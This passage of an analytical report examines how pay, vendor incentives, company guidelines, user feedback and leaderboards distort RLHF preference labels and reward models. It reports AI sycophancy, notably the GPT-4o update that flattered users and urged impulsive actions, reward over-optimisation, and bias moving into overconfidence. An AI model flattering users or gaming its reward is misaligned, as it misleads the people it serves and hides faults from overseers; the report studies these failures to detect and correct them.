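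On that reasoning, raters who compare chatbot answers might respond more strongly than the participants who compared videos. A language model can read two explanations of tax law and give a convincing verdict, and a generalist paid $15 an hour may well trust it. This is an inference, because Han and Yi studied short office tasks in which the rules allowed AI use, and no one in their experiment labelled preferences. The fixed pay in their experiment also differs from a piece rate, because participants who finished sooner could not move on to more paid tasks.

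Access to the model raised scores for the work under every form of pay, by about 0.4 standard deviations under fixed pay, 0.7 under performance pay and 0.8 in tournaments. Of the differences between forms of pay, only the one between tournaments and fixed pay came close to statistical significance. These gains help an employer who wants a well-edited news release, but a company that buys preference labels may want to know what people think of a response. If a rater passes on a chatbot's verdict, the company has paid a person for another model's opinion.

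The company might not notice if raters consult the same chatbot, because their labels will tend to agree and the usual checks use agreement as a sign of quality. Averaging the labels would not remove the mistakes they share. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk point out that when a model judges comparisons, a style found in its own responses can enter the labels and pass into the model trained on them. Paying for better work could therefore raise the measured quality of the labels while reducing how much human judgement they contain.

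Companies try to prevent raters from using chatbots. Nvidia's rules barred help from AI models, and Mercor required Katya to install monitoring software. Monitoring makes it riskier to use a chatbot on the same computer, but it cannot easily detect one on a phone. With or without monitoring, the form of pay affects the temptation. Han and Yi also cite a 2026 experiment by Greiner and colleagues, in which people relied more on an algorithm's advice under performance pay and tournaments than under fixed pay. Everyone in the experiment received the advice without asking for it.

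Tournaments encouraged use of the model less among participants who expected their rivals to use it, perhaps because it might make all their answers alike. One participant explained that in a group of only ten, a person's own answer would stand out. Ranking raters against one another might therefore encourage chatbot use less than paying each rater for measured quality, but only if standing out improved a rater's rank. If a vendor ranked raters by how often they agreed with the majority, a chatbot that predicted the majority's choice would help raters who used it.

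### When strain changes the preference itself

Poor working conditions might also affect the labels of a rater who reads carefully and has nothing to gain from either choice. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose that raters under sustained psychological strain come to prefer answers that acknowledge a user's feelings at once, validate them without reservation, and delay mentioning coping strategies or professional help. An assistant trained with a reward model based on these choices could learn to comfort a person in crisis for longer than is good for them.

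The strain could come from an earlier job, if a vendor moves people from screening violent content to comparing responses. In that case, a rater's choices should depend on what the vendor had assigned before. The strain could also come from the comparisons themselves, when the prompts are about abuse or suicide. The choices should then drift during a session as distressing material accumulates. Money worries may also contribute, and 86% of the workers in the union's survey worried about meeting their financial responsibilities.

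Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk have not tested the hypothesis and report no data from raters. Most of the evidence they cite for psychological strain comes from content moderators, and they acknowledge that there is little evidence about people who compare responses. Their most direct prediction is that the longer raters have been exposed to disturbing content, the more they will prefer validating responses. Only companies and vendors have the records to check this prediction.

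Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk plan a pilot study to find out whether the proposed measures of emotional style are reliable. It would collect 3,000 responses from three successive versions of an open model, Tulu 3 8B, to prompts about grief, loneliness, ordinary facts and borderline safety cases. The study would not settle whether the raters' state affects a model's style, because any differences between the versions could come from their training methods or data. Some of the preference ratings behind the model also came from GPT-4o rather than people. If a commercial assistant seems unusually warm, its developer may simply have wanted it that way. Testing the effect of the raters' state would require comparing the same raters' choices under calm and stressful conditions. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk note that this would need ethical review because it could distress people again.

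### The missing measurement

No public study has varied raters' pay and trained reward models on the resulting labels, so we have no measurement of how much a dollar, a deadline or a rejected task changes a learned reward. The values in the examples, a λ of 3 per dollar and an η of 0.7, are only illustrations. For physicians, Clemens and Gottlieb could estimate the response to fees because Medicare had changed its fees by redrawing its payment regions and had kept the billing records.

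Mercor's change from Musen to Nova may have produced similar records. Thousands of people had been doing one job at $21 an hour, and some of them went on to do what they described as the same job at $16. If the company still has both sets of labels, it could check whether each rater became quicker, less consistent or more inclined towards long answers after the cut. Following the same people across both projects would keep the departure of others from distorting the result. However, the projects may have used different prompts, and the contractors on Nova had already lost one job. A drop in quality could also reflect resentment at the cut as much as the lower wage. Because both projects paid by the hour, these records could show the effect of a lower rate, but not the effect of paying for each comparison.

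## How do the interests of vendors, AI companies and platforms enter the feedback?

Mercor paid the raters on Musen by the hour, but it earned money by selling their work to Meta. The interests of such businesses can affect a reward model even if pay doesn't affect the raters' choices. A vendor needs labels that its client will accept, an AI company decides what counts as a good response, and a platform gains when users like what they read.

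### Vendors and the client's checks

Suppose a client pays $10 for each label it accepts, and the vendor has already paid the rater. If the vendor deletes a label it suspects is careless, it gives up the $10. If it delivers the label, it loses the $10 and some of the client's trust only if the client notices the problem. So the vendor has a strong reason to remove bad labels that the client would catch, but a weak reason to remove those that look fine.

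The client's checks can also change what the vendor teaches its raters. One common check, which Wang and colleagues used to filter the Nvidia dataset, is whether raters agree. On a pair where 60% of careful raters would choose the same response, two of them agree only 52% of the time. If the vendor advises its raters to pick the more detailed answer when they are unsure, and 90% of them do so on this pair, agreement rises to 82%. The labels then look much better, but they record the vendor's advice. A trainer who wants consistent work could give such advice in good faith.

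Hoping for another contract also gives a vendor reasons to do good work, but this does not always seem to be enough. Lambert writes that data companies have repeatedly failed to deliver what they agreed to until the customer threatened legal or financial action. Volume can be a problem for the buyer too. Near the end of its contract, a team new to RLHF may still have to collect labels on responses from a model it has little confidence in. Lambert thinks AI companies probably never use millions of dollars' worth of the data they buy. That would waste money but keep some poor labels out of the reward model.

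The best-known case of bad data comes from Scale AI's work for Google. *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into* (Landymore) summarises an investigation by *Inc.* magazine, which had obtained internal documents. Scale AI was supposed to staff a programme called Bulba Experts with specialists, but over 11 months between March 2023 and April 2024, contributors flooded it with what the documents called spam, including gibberish, false information and text from ChatGPT. Former contractors told *Inc.* that many spammers still got paid, and that some whom the company caught returned by disguising their location. A former manager recalled that clients required certain degrees but that nobody verified them.

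Scale AI said that the story was full of inaccuracies and that it had "clear safeguards in place to detect and remove spam" before delivery. Both accounts could be partly true, since a vendor can pay for bad work and then delete it. Most of the examples of spam are pieces of writing. Gibberish is much easier to recognise than a careless choice between two responses, so safeguards that caught gibberish might have missed bad preference labels.

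Vendors often know more about the quality of individual raters' work than their clients do. TechRepublic's *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files* describes spreadsheets, left open to the public, in which Scale AI marked individual contractors as "high quality", "low quality" or "cheating". A client with such a list could weight each rater's labels accordingly. It is unclear whether clients normally receive one, and a vendor that has already sold a suspect rater's labels has little reason to share it.

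More recently, Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, spoke to three contractors on OpenAI projects and saw internal documents. Some of the contractors review the work of others. Their instructions forbid them to use AI detection software, because it is unreliable, or to tell raters why they suspect them of using AI, because that would help raters hide it. Reviewers look instead for repetitive wording, telltale punctuation and work finished very quickly. One contractor said that vendors dismissed people for using AI "all the time". Mercor, which employed two of the three, told Cox that its contracts prohibit using AI for this work and that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has done so.

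Most of these signs appear in prose, so a rater who takes a chatbot's verdict, waits a few minutes and writes their own explanation would show few of them. The dismissals therefore show that the vendors enforce the rule, but not how many raters break it.

A fourth contractor, who had worked on models for several companies, admitted to choosing at random or deliberately picking the worst response, and wondered whether it made any difference among hundreds of raters. One such rater would make very little difference. But if 5% of a workforce always picked the worse response, then on a pair where raters otherwise choose the better response 60% of the time, that share would fall to 57%. The drop would be the same if every rater flipped a coin on 30% of items.

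### Instructions that every rater follows

An AI company can change what a reward model learns even when no one is careless, because it writes the raters' instructions. *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I’m Even Mentioned in It)* (Casilli, 2025) reproduces a *Guardian* report in which a worker at GlobalLogic, a vendor whose projects included Google's Gemini, described the job. She saw a prompt and two responses, chose the response that best fitted the guidelines, and rated it according to how it violated them. Her labels recorded how well a response matched Google's rules, even though she might have preferred the other one.

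In its guidelines for Bard, Gemini's predecessor, Google told raters that they did "not need to perform a rigorous fact check" when judging how helpful an answer was (Fortune, 2023). One sample answer about Michael Jackson dated his film *Moonwalker* to 1983 instead of 1988. Google acknowledged the mistake in the guidelines but called it minor in the context of the question. Alex Hanna, a former Google AI ethicist, told Fortune that it was still troubling for a chatbot to get main facts wrong.

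Suppose raters carefully compare an accurate but dull answer with a livelier one that contains a wrong date, and are paid the same whichever they choose. Without instructions from the company, accuracy adds 1.0 to the log-odds that they choose the dull answer and liveliness subtracts 0.6. The total is 0.4, so 60% of them choose the accurate answer. If the company tells them to treat wrong dates as minor, and they halve the weight they give to accuracy, the total falls to −0.1 and only 47.5% choose it. The instruction alone would lead the reward model to score the livelier answer slightly higher.

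The usual checks would not expose this. The company would write its gold questions according to the same guidelines, so the raters who followed them most closely would get the best scores. Reversing a bonus would not reveal it either, because the instruction has become part of q. *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lodoen and Orchard, 2025) cites research by Parmar and colleagues, which found that this "instruction bias" can make a model look better than it is. One would expect this if the people who test a model follow the same instructions as the people who trained it.

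Fortune did not report why Google wrote the rule. Google may have wanted to avoid paying for the time it takes to check facts, and it may also have thought that most people asking who Michael Jackson was would not care about the year. Some raters blamed commercial pressure for poor quality. In May 2023, a contract worker for the vendor Appen wrote to the US Congress that the pace of the work would make Bard a "faulty" and "dangerous" product.

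Guidelines can also work against what users enjoy. Cox (2026), in *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, reports that OpenAI has hundreds of contractors read and rate replies to real ChatGPT users, and that it directs them in its documents to make the chatbot less sycophantic and less inclined to present itself as human. A user might well have preferred the flattering reply. The guideline may still serve a commercial purpose, since OpenAI faces lawsuits that partly blame an earlier model's sycophancy for several suicides. A company may want its assistant to be likeable so that customers stay, but also restrained enough to avoid lawsuits.

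Vendors write instructions too. Futurism describes leaked safety guidelines on subjects including medical advice, hate speech and violence from Surge AI, whose contractors train models such as Claude. Some details of a model's behaviour may therefore come from a vendor's interpretation of what its client wants.

The company can also shape the labels less visibly, by choosing the prompts and the raters. For a Scale AI project called Xylophone, xAI chose 700 prompts intended to improve conversation. A reward model learns most about the situations its prompts cover, so a company that buys mainly labels on casual conversation will get a reward model that has learned little about, say, tax advice. Lodoen and Orchard report that OpenAI selected raters for an early model who agreed with one another often, 76% of the time. Anthropic selected raters who wrote well, and they agreed 63% of the time.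 Selecting for agreement removes careful raters with unusual tastes as well as careless ones.

### Users who rate for free

Users who click thumbs-up on an assistant's replies are unpaid and follow no guidelines, which avoids many of the problems described so far. But they nearly always judge replies to their own messages. Lambert mentions a question inspired by OpenAI co-founder John Schulman about whether the person who writes a prompt should also compare the responses, because separating the two jobs might reduce sycophancy. If a reply lavishly praises a weak business plan, a paid rater can see that the plan is weak, while the user who wrote it is more likely to click thumbs-up.

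The platform benefits from that approval, but how much depends on how it earns money. A flat subscription resembles capitation, because the company receives the same amount from someone who sends ten messages a month as from someone who sends a thousand and costs more to serve. It gains when customers renew, but has no direct reason to prolong their conversations. Charging for use is closer to fee-for-service, as would be advertising alongside conversations, because longer conversations would bring in more money. This is an inference from the forms of payment, and a company could still decide to keep such interests out of its training.

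The best-documented case of user approval changing an assistant is an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. OpenAI began releasing the update on 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. By 27 April it had concluded that the model was behaving badly, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

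OpenAI then published two explanations. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, described the model as "overly supportive but disingenuous" and said that OpenAI had focused too much on short-term feedback. It mentioned thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks only as one of the signals OpenAI uses to teach its models. The second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), said that the model had also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. It disclosed that the update had added a reward signal based on those clicks. OpenAI believed that the update's changes had together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

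This could happen without anyone deciding to reward flattery. Suppose a candid reply beats a flattering one by 0.6 on the primary signal, while the flattering reply wins by 0.5 on the users' signal. If the primary signal has 80% of the weight and the users' signal has the rest, the candid reply leads by 0.8 × 0.6 − 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.38. If the primary signal's weight falls to 40%, the flattering reply leads by 0.06. The flattering reply wins whenever that weight is below about 45%, even if users' opinions stay the same. These numbers are illustrative, because OpenAI did not publish its own.

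The episode is limited evidence against thumbs-up data, because the update also changed how the model used memory and more recent data. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change might have contributed. It described the effect of user feedback as likely, but did not publish a comparison of the same model trained with and without the thumbs-up data.

User approval also influenced OpenAI's decision to release the model. Its automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers had said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but the company had no test for sycophancy to confirm their impression. It released the model because of users' positive signals, and later called this the wrong decision. Such trials measure clicks, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. Even if a company never trained on this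 data, it could make its assistant more flattering over time by repeatedly releasing whichever version users liked best in a short trial.

OpenAI said it would let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when user trials looked good, and would give heavy weight to long-term user satisfaction. Giving weight to long-term satisfaction is probably an improvement, since people may come to regret advice that pleased them at first. But it would not remove the commercial interest, because a company that sells subscriptions also wants its customers to be satisfied months later.

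Models are still sometimes sycophantic. The software developer Simon Willison quotes figures that Anthropic published in 2026 on conversations in which people asked Claude for personal guidance. An automatic classifier found sycophancy in 9% of these conversations overall, but in 38% of those about spirituality and 25% of those about relationships. The figures don't show the cause, which could be paid raters' labels, users' feedback or the original training text.

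### Leaderboards that reward popularity

A company can also profit from the approval of people who are not its customers. Chatbot Arena, run by LMArena, is a website where anyone can enter a prompt, read responses from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. LMArena uses the Bradley-Terry model to turn the votes into a public ranking, and a high rank attracts press coverage and customers.

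In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined about two million of these contests and 243 models. They found that some companies had tested many private versions of a model before publishing one. Meta had 27 on the site shortly before it released its Llama 4 models. Several of the researchers disclose that they work for Cohere, a competitor whose models were also on the leaderboard.

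Private testing can raise a company's score in two ways. The first is luck. Suppose a company enters 27 identical copies of a model, and chance shifts each copy's score by about 10 points. The highest score will then be about 20 points too high on average. Singh and colleagues tested this with two identical copies of a Cohere model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* correctly points out that this difference is within the margin of error.

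LMArena also argues that any gain from luck soon disappears because the published model keeps collecting new votes, and its case on this point is stronger than that of Singh and colleagues. It estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes, which shrinks to zero as more votes arrive. Singh and colleagues report much larger gains from simulations, but these depend on how widely they assumed the versions' scores would vary. Their text is also inconsistent, giving a gain of about 100 points from 10 versions in one place and 50 points from 20 in another.

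The second way is to find the version that voters actually like best, and new votes will not reverse that gain. LMArena regards this as a benefit because it thinks a good benchmark should help companies identify their best models. But the model that voters like best may not be the best for other purposes. In April 2025, LMArena said in a statement quoted by Willison (2025) that Meta should have made it clearer that its Llama 4 entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". LMArena then added the version Meta had released publicly and changed its policies.

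Singh and colleagues also tested what a company could gain by training on Chatbot Arena data. They trained three copies of a small model, varying only the share of training data that came from the site, and compared each with a Llama model on Arena Hard, the test that Nvidia had used. They also gave each copy MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

| Share of training data from Chatbot Arena | Wins on Arena Hard | Score on MMLU |
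|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The model became about twice as likely to win on requests like those in its training data, while its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, stayed flat or fell slightly. LMArena objects that a language model judged the Arena Hard answers, so the experiment does not show that human voters would have reacted the same way. Singh and colleagues had already noted that Arena Hard's rankings closely match those from the site's voters. That makes a gain among voters plausible, but its size is unknown. The MMLU result does not rule out a real improvement, because a model could become much better at conversation without learning any new facts.

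Volunteers' votes and prompts are valuable to the companies that receive them. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all the data from the site. LMArena disputes their figure of 8.8% for the share of open models, which anyone can download, and puts it at 40.9%. Much of the disagreement is about definitions, because Singh and colleagues count fully open models separately from those whose developers release only the finished parameters. Their figures for the two groups add up to 38.6%.

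Vendors also have an interest in rankings. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) lists Scale AI among the organisations that run private leaderboards. Scale AI sells data to AI companies, so it may be ranking its own customers. That would give it a reason to favour them, though it is not evidence that it has. The paper also warns that models may overfit to the formats and subjects that are popular on Chatbot Arena.

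### Whose preference is it?

An AI company is entitled to decide how its product behaves. If OpenAI instructs raters to mark down flattery, its reward model learns OpenAI's policy, and many users would probably approve. Lodoen and Orchard object to describing the result as human preference. Drawing on work by Arzberger and colleagues, they argue that such universal language hides whose values a model has learned. Users cannot find out who the raters were, and the model's answers seem to have no author.

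LMArena does not tell its voters what to prefer. In a statement quoted by The Decoder, it said that helping models optimise for the preferences of millions of people is "a positive thing". But the votes come from people who choose to visit LMArena, and they cover only the prompts those people bring. Singh and colleagues note that its users lean towards software developers. In one sample of 33,000 conversations, dozens of questions mentioned *Star Trek* and none mentioned Chaucer.

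Whether an influence counts as contamination therefore depends on what the buyer wants the labels to record. If Google wanted to know which answers followed its policy, the labels should have reflected its rule about fact-checking, but not any private advice from a vendor to prefer detailed answers. If it wanted to know what the public prefers, both influences would be contamination. In the GPT-4o case, the clicks may have accurately recorded what pleased people at the time. OpenAI considered the result a failure because its published rules for its models discourage sycophancy, and because it did not think pleasing people in the moment served them well.

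A guideline is harder to judge when the company does not explain it. Google could have classed a wrong date as a minor error because it had studied what readers care about, or because it wanted raters to work faster. The raters would have produced the same labels either way.

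## Do the distortions survive training, and can they be found and removed?

Random mistakes in preference labels do limited harm, but a bias that most raters share survives training, which can strengthen it. Such a bias is also hard to find because the usual tests compare a reward model with labels that contain the same bias.

### Random mistakes

In *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024) treated a large reward model's preference labels as correct, deliberately made a chosen share of them wrong, and used DPO to train a small language model on the result. They then measured how often the model's responses beat those it had given before this training. When fewer than 30% of the labels were wrong, raising the error rate by 10 percentage points lowered the win rate by less than 10 points. Above 40%, the same increase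 could lower it by 20 to 30 points. Training still improved the responses when 45% of the labels were wrong, but made them worse when half were.

Going by these figures, raters who flip coins seem to do less damage than one might fear. A rater who flips a coin on 30% of items gets only about 15% of the clear cases wrong. Raters would have to flip coins on 80% of items to get 40% of the clear cases wrong.

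Estimates for real datasets are higher. Gao and colleagues put the share of wrong labels at 20% to 40%, and *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates 39% for HH-RLHF, a public dataset from Anthropic. But these estimates may count honest differences of opinion as mistakes.

Newer experiments also show that reward models tolerate many random errors. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), a reward model trained with 25% random labels scored 0.804 on RewardBench, where guessing scores about 0.5. The score fell to 0.722 with 75% random labels and to 0.532 with entirely random labels. Scores on difficult conversations fell more sharply, from 0.678 with 25% random labels to 0.548 with 75%.

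Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, trained reward models on 600 to 300,000 labels from a much larger reward model. The benefit of more labels followed much the same curve when about a third of them were reversed at random. The gain grows roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of labels, so each extra label soon adds little. In all these experiments the errors were artificial, and both Aouad and colleagues and Gao and colleagues used a model in place of human judgement.

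### A bias that raters share

A simple way to use a reward model is to have an assistant write 16 responses to a prompt and keep the one with the highest score, a method called best-of-16. If the quality of the responses follows a bell curve and the reward equals quality, the chosen response will on average be 1.77 standard deviations better than the mean. Random ratings that shrink every reward gap by the same fraction do not change this, because the same response still scores highest.

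Now suppose that pay has led raters to favour long responses, so that

reward = quality + 0.5 × length

Length is also measured in standard deviations and is unrelated to quality. The variance of the reward is 1 + 0.5² = 1.25, so its standard deviation is 1.118, and the best of 16 responses has an average reward of 1.77 × 1.118 = 1.97. On average, each point of reward comes with 0.8 points of quality and 0.4 points of length. The chosen response is therefore 1.58 standard deviations better than average instead of 1.77, and 0.79 standard deviations longer. The loss of quality is modest, but the responses are noticeably longer for no good reason.

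Random errors from training a reward model on too few labels would reduce quality by the same amount if they were the same size. In the simplest case, though, four times as many labels would halve those errors and raise quality to 1.71. Collecting more labels from the same raters on the same terms would leave the preference for length at 0.5.

Shapira and colleagues tested whether selecting high-scoring responses strengthens a bias already in the reward. They separated prompts on which a reward model favoured agreeing with a user's mistake from those on which it favoured correcting the mistake. As they chose the highest-scoring response from more candidates, it agreed with the user more often on the first group of prompts and less often on the second. According to their theory, optimising against a reward makes any behaviour more common if it is overrepresented among high-scoring responses.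 They studied sycophancy, but the same mathematics would apply to a bias caused by how raters are paid.

### When more optimisation makes the assistant worse

Optimising an assistant too hard against an imperfect reward model can make it worse, which is called over-optimisation. Aouad and colleagues summarise a 2023 experiment by Gao, Schulman and Hilton in which the true reward first rose as the assistant moved away from its original behaviour, then levelled off or fell.

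In the best-of-16 example, quality never falls, because choosing from more candidates raises both quality and length. But users may tolerate slightly long responses and still strongly dislike very long ones. Suppose a response loses value equal to the square of the difference between its length and the average length. The table compares the chosen response with one picked at random.

| Candidates | Reward | Quality | Length | Change in value to the user |
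|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.97 | 1.58 | 0.79 | +1.10 |
| 50 | 2.51 | 2.01 | 1.01 | +1.16 |
| 1,000 | 3.62 | 2.90 | 1.45 | +0.97 |

The value to the user peaks at around 50 candidates, but the reward keeps rising after that. A developer who watched only the reward would not know when to stop.

Developers usually limit how far training can move an assistant from its original behaviour. Aouad and colleagues calculate that this limit should grow with the logarithm of the number of labels, since a reward model trained on more labels can withstand more optimisation. They assume that label errors are random. If raters share a bias, a developer who bought more labels and followed this rule would optimise harder against a reward that was just as biased as before.

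### Why accuracy tests can miss the damage

Reward models are usually tested on labels held back from training, by how often they give the higher score to the response that the rater chose. In the example, the biased reward picks the better of two random responses 85% of the time. But if the raters who supplied the held-back labels chose strictly by the same biased reward, the test would rank the biased model above a model that measured only quality, by 100% to 85%.

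Accuracy can be a poor warning of corrupted training labels, even when the test labels are unchanged. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, trained reward models on HH-RLHF after randomly swapping the chosen and rejected responses in some pairs. Swapping 10% of the training labels lowered accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points. The average gap between the scores of chosen and rejected responses shrank much faster, halving at about 16% of labels swapped in a small model and 33% in a larger one.

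Wu then used the reward models to choose the best of up to 64 responses. When scored by a reward model trained on the original labels, the responses chosen by the model trained with half its labels swapped were no better than random choices. Yet the swapped-label model's own scores for its choices rose with every increase in the number of candidates. It also tended to give longer responses higher scores, although randomly swapping half the labels leaves no preference for length to learn. Some of a reward model's preference for length can therefore come from the underlying model or the training method, so an auditor should not attribute all of it to the raters.

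It also mattered which labels were wrong. Swapping the labels on the 30% of pairs with the smallest score gaps nearly destroyed what the reward model had learned, while swapping those on the 30% with the largest gaps left it mostly intact. This is worrying because pay that depends on approval should most affect the labels on close pairs. However, Wu swapped all of the closest pairs, whereas pay would change only some of them, and mostly in one direction.

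*When Human Preferences Flip* (2025), however, reports that accuracy fell sharply as more labels were reversed. Its results are not directly comparable with Wu's, because the study tested assistants trained directly on preference labels, with DPO and similar methods, and modelled errors that depended on features of the responses.

A low accuracy score can also be misleading. *SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2025) examined a public reward model that disagreed with 26% of the HH-RLHF labels it had been trained on. When GPT-4 Turbo judged the same pairs, it agreed with the human label on 86% of those where the reward model had agreed with the label both before and after that training, but on only 34% of those where the reward model had disagreed both times. Some of the labels in the second group may be wrong, in which case a reward model that matched them all would be worse.

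Revel and colleagues offer a more informative test. They estimate how much each of 19 features adds to a response's score when the others stay the same. Harmlessness added 2.09 points and eloquence added 0.81, although nobody had set out to reward eloquence. An auditor could add length, confidence or anything else that a vendor's reviewers are said to like to the list of features. The results would show what the reward model favours, but not whether pay is the reason.

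### Finding the cause

The most direct way to find out whether pay is the reason is the experiment described earlier, in which randomly assigned groups of raters label the same items on different terms. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference as small as that between 57% and 60%, the company would need about 4,200 labels from each group, or somewhat more because labels from the same rater tend to be alike. At $10 each, 8,400 labels would cost $84,000, about a sixth of the price of the small contract that Lambert describes, and the company could still use the labels for training. But the experiment would not measure the effect of anything the groups share, such as the guidelines.

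Recording the terms of pay with each label costs almost nothing. A company could then compare labels from before and after a pay cut, and give more weight to labels collected on better terms. If it had also varied pay at random, it could include the effect of pay as a separate term when fitting the reward model, then leave that term out when scoring responses. Without random variation, it could use the records only as a guide to where distortions might be, because better-paid projects may differ in other ways too.

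The records should cover raters' training and the wording of their questions as well as their pay. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues asked people to compare short journeys by a vehicle in a simple game. They changed people's stated preferences by training them to apply a particular rule and, in some settings, just by rewording the question. Raters who compare chatbot responses may react differently, but a company that changed its pay and its wording at the same time would not know which had changed the labels.

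Giving raters the same item more than once can show how much their judgement varies, but it cannot detect a habit they apply consistently. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* describes a rater who scored the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on different occasions. Another rater gave the highest possible harm score to a request for help in overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems, and the lowest to a reworded version of the request.

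Removing inconsistent raters can also change the majority's verdict. In one of the paper's datasets, the more consistent half of the raters scored content about 13 points more harmful on a 100-point scale. Dropping highly inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of prompts. The researchers did not train a reward model on the filtered labels, so it is unclear whether the new verdicts were better.

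Asking raters to explain their choices may help less than it seems. Wu had 50 people choose between pairs of AI responses, then sometimes showed them the response they had rejected and asked why they had preferred it. They failed to notice 91% of these swaps, and their explanations were similar in length and timing to those they gave for their real choices. A rater who chose a response to protect their pay could probably justify it just as easily, perhaps without realising that money had influenced the choice.

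Modelling each rater separately would identify people whose habits differ from their colleagues', but a habit that everyone shares would still look like quality. It also takes many labels from each person, and Nvidia's raters supplied only about 20 to 30 each on average. If a rater chose the longer response in 60% of 25 pairs, the margin of error would be about 20 percentage points. Vendors see a rater's work across many projects, so they are better placed than their clients to build such models.

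### Removing a bias without creating another

One possible repair is to give less weight to labels that look unreliable. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, had an AI judge estimate the probability D that each chosen response reflected a known error of reasoning, such as the gambler's fallacy. The weight of the label was then

1 / (1 + exp(−k(θ − D)))

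Here θ is the probability of bias at which a label gets half weight, and k controls how sharply the weight falls around that point. If θ is 0.5 and k is 10, a label with a 20% chance of bias gets a weight of 0.95, and one with an 80% chance gets 0.05.

The researchers simulated raters who preferred the biased answer three times out of four. After ordinary training on these labels, the assistant answered only 1.8% of test questions correctly, compared with 67.6% when they used the weights. The original model got 42.4% before this training. But the repair depended on the judge's ability to recognise the error. Results improved by over 80 percentage points for the 21 kinds of bias that the judge detected with more than 85% accuracy, but by one point at most for the four on which it did little better than guessing.

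Distortions caused by pay are probably among the harder ones to find and remove. A judge can recognise the gambler's fallacy by reading an answer, but it can't see a rater's financial reason for choosing that answer. Horter and colleagues also corrected one of their judges using 20 checked examples of each kind of bias, and nobody has a comparable set of labels known to be distorted by pay.

If an audit finds that a reward model favours length, the developer could subtract points for length. In the best-of-16 example, subtracting 0.5 × length would restore the full 1.77 of quality. But real features overlap, and Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) found in *Reward Bias Substitution* that removing one bias can strengthen another. They trained a small language model against a public reward model and penalised long responses. The average response shrank from 204 tokens (pieces of words) to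 170, as intended. But the model also expressed more confidence in its answers, and its accuracy on TriviaQA, a test of factual questions, fell from 56% to 41%. Neither changed when they trained the model without the penalty. One likely reason is that cautious qualifications make a response longer.

A developer who checked only length would have called this a success. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no test on a fixed set of responses can always distinguish a bias that is gone from one that has moved to another feature. Developers therefore need to examine what the assistant writes after training, and measure at least its length, confidence and sycophancy as well as its correctness. None of the 30 published repairs the researchers reviewed came with all this evidence. Even the full set of measurements would miss a bias that had moved to a feature they don't cover.

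### AI judges, rubrics and automatic checks

AI companies can avoid paying raters for each comparison by using a language model as the judge. But the model may have learned its preferences from raters whose pay influenced their choices. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) defines an AI judge's bias as any difference between its preferences and those of humans. By that definition, a judge that perfectly copied raters who favoured long answers for the money would be unbiased.

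AI judges have their own weaknesses. Wu asked language models which of two responses was better, then told them that the other was much better and that they should reconsider. The median of the 13 models switched its choice 91% of the time.

Cheap AI labels do not solve this, because a judge's errors tend to repeat. *ABC-Align* (2026) points out that collecting more of these labels does not average the errors away, and that removing them requires something external to compare the labels with, such as human labels or checked answers. It cites a 2025 proof that if the judge is no more accurate than the model it is judging, even unlimited AI labels cannot reduce the number of checked labels needed by more than half, unless the company accepts some bias.

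Another option is a written rubric, a list of criteria that an AI judge applies to each response. Anyone can read a rubric and object to a bad criterion, whereas a reward model's preferences are hidden in billions of parameters. But companies also pay people to write rubrics, and a writer paid for each accepted criterion has a reason to choose ones that reviewers will readily approve, such as "cites at least three sources", over ones that are harder to defend, such as "does not overwhelm a worried reader". This is an inference from the form of pay, and nobody appears to have measured it. One poor criterion could do more damage than one poor label, because the judge would apply it to every response.

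Automatic checks, such as running a program or comparing a mathematical answer with an answer key, are the best protection where they are possible, because they don't depend on a rater's opinion of the response. Someone still has to write the tests and the key, though. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) describes faults in checking software as often fixable, but wrong answers in large datasets as a persistent problem, and notes that real errors are often systematic. A person paid by the item to write answer keys can save time in the same ways as a rater, but another expert can prove an answer key wrong, which is rarely possible for a preference.

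### How much still depends on human preferences?

AI companies were still paying people to judge responses in 2026, as the Anthropic and OpenAI projects described earlier show. The published accounts of those projects do not include the share of training that depends on human labels, so the importance of those labels relative to AI judges and automatic checks is unknown.

*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* considers whether human feedback will become less important as companies use more of these alternatives. It leaves the question open, but holds that training based on preferences remains central to safety, personalisation and evaluation. These areas often have no program to run or answer key to consult.

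Fewer human labels could have just as much influence. If a company used 10,000 human labels to correct an AI judge, and the judge then labelled a million comparisons, any bias the raters shared could affect all million. But paying well for 10,000 labels and checking them carefully is much cheaper than doing the same for a million.

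## Can pay tied to checks buy careful labels?

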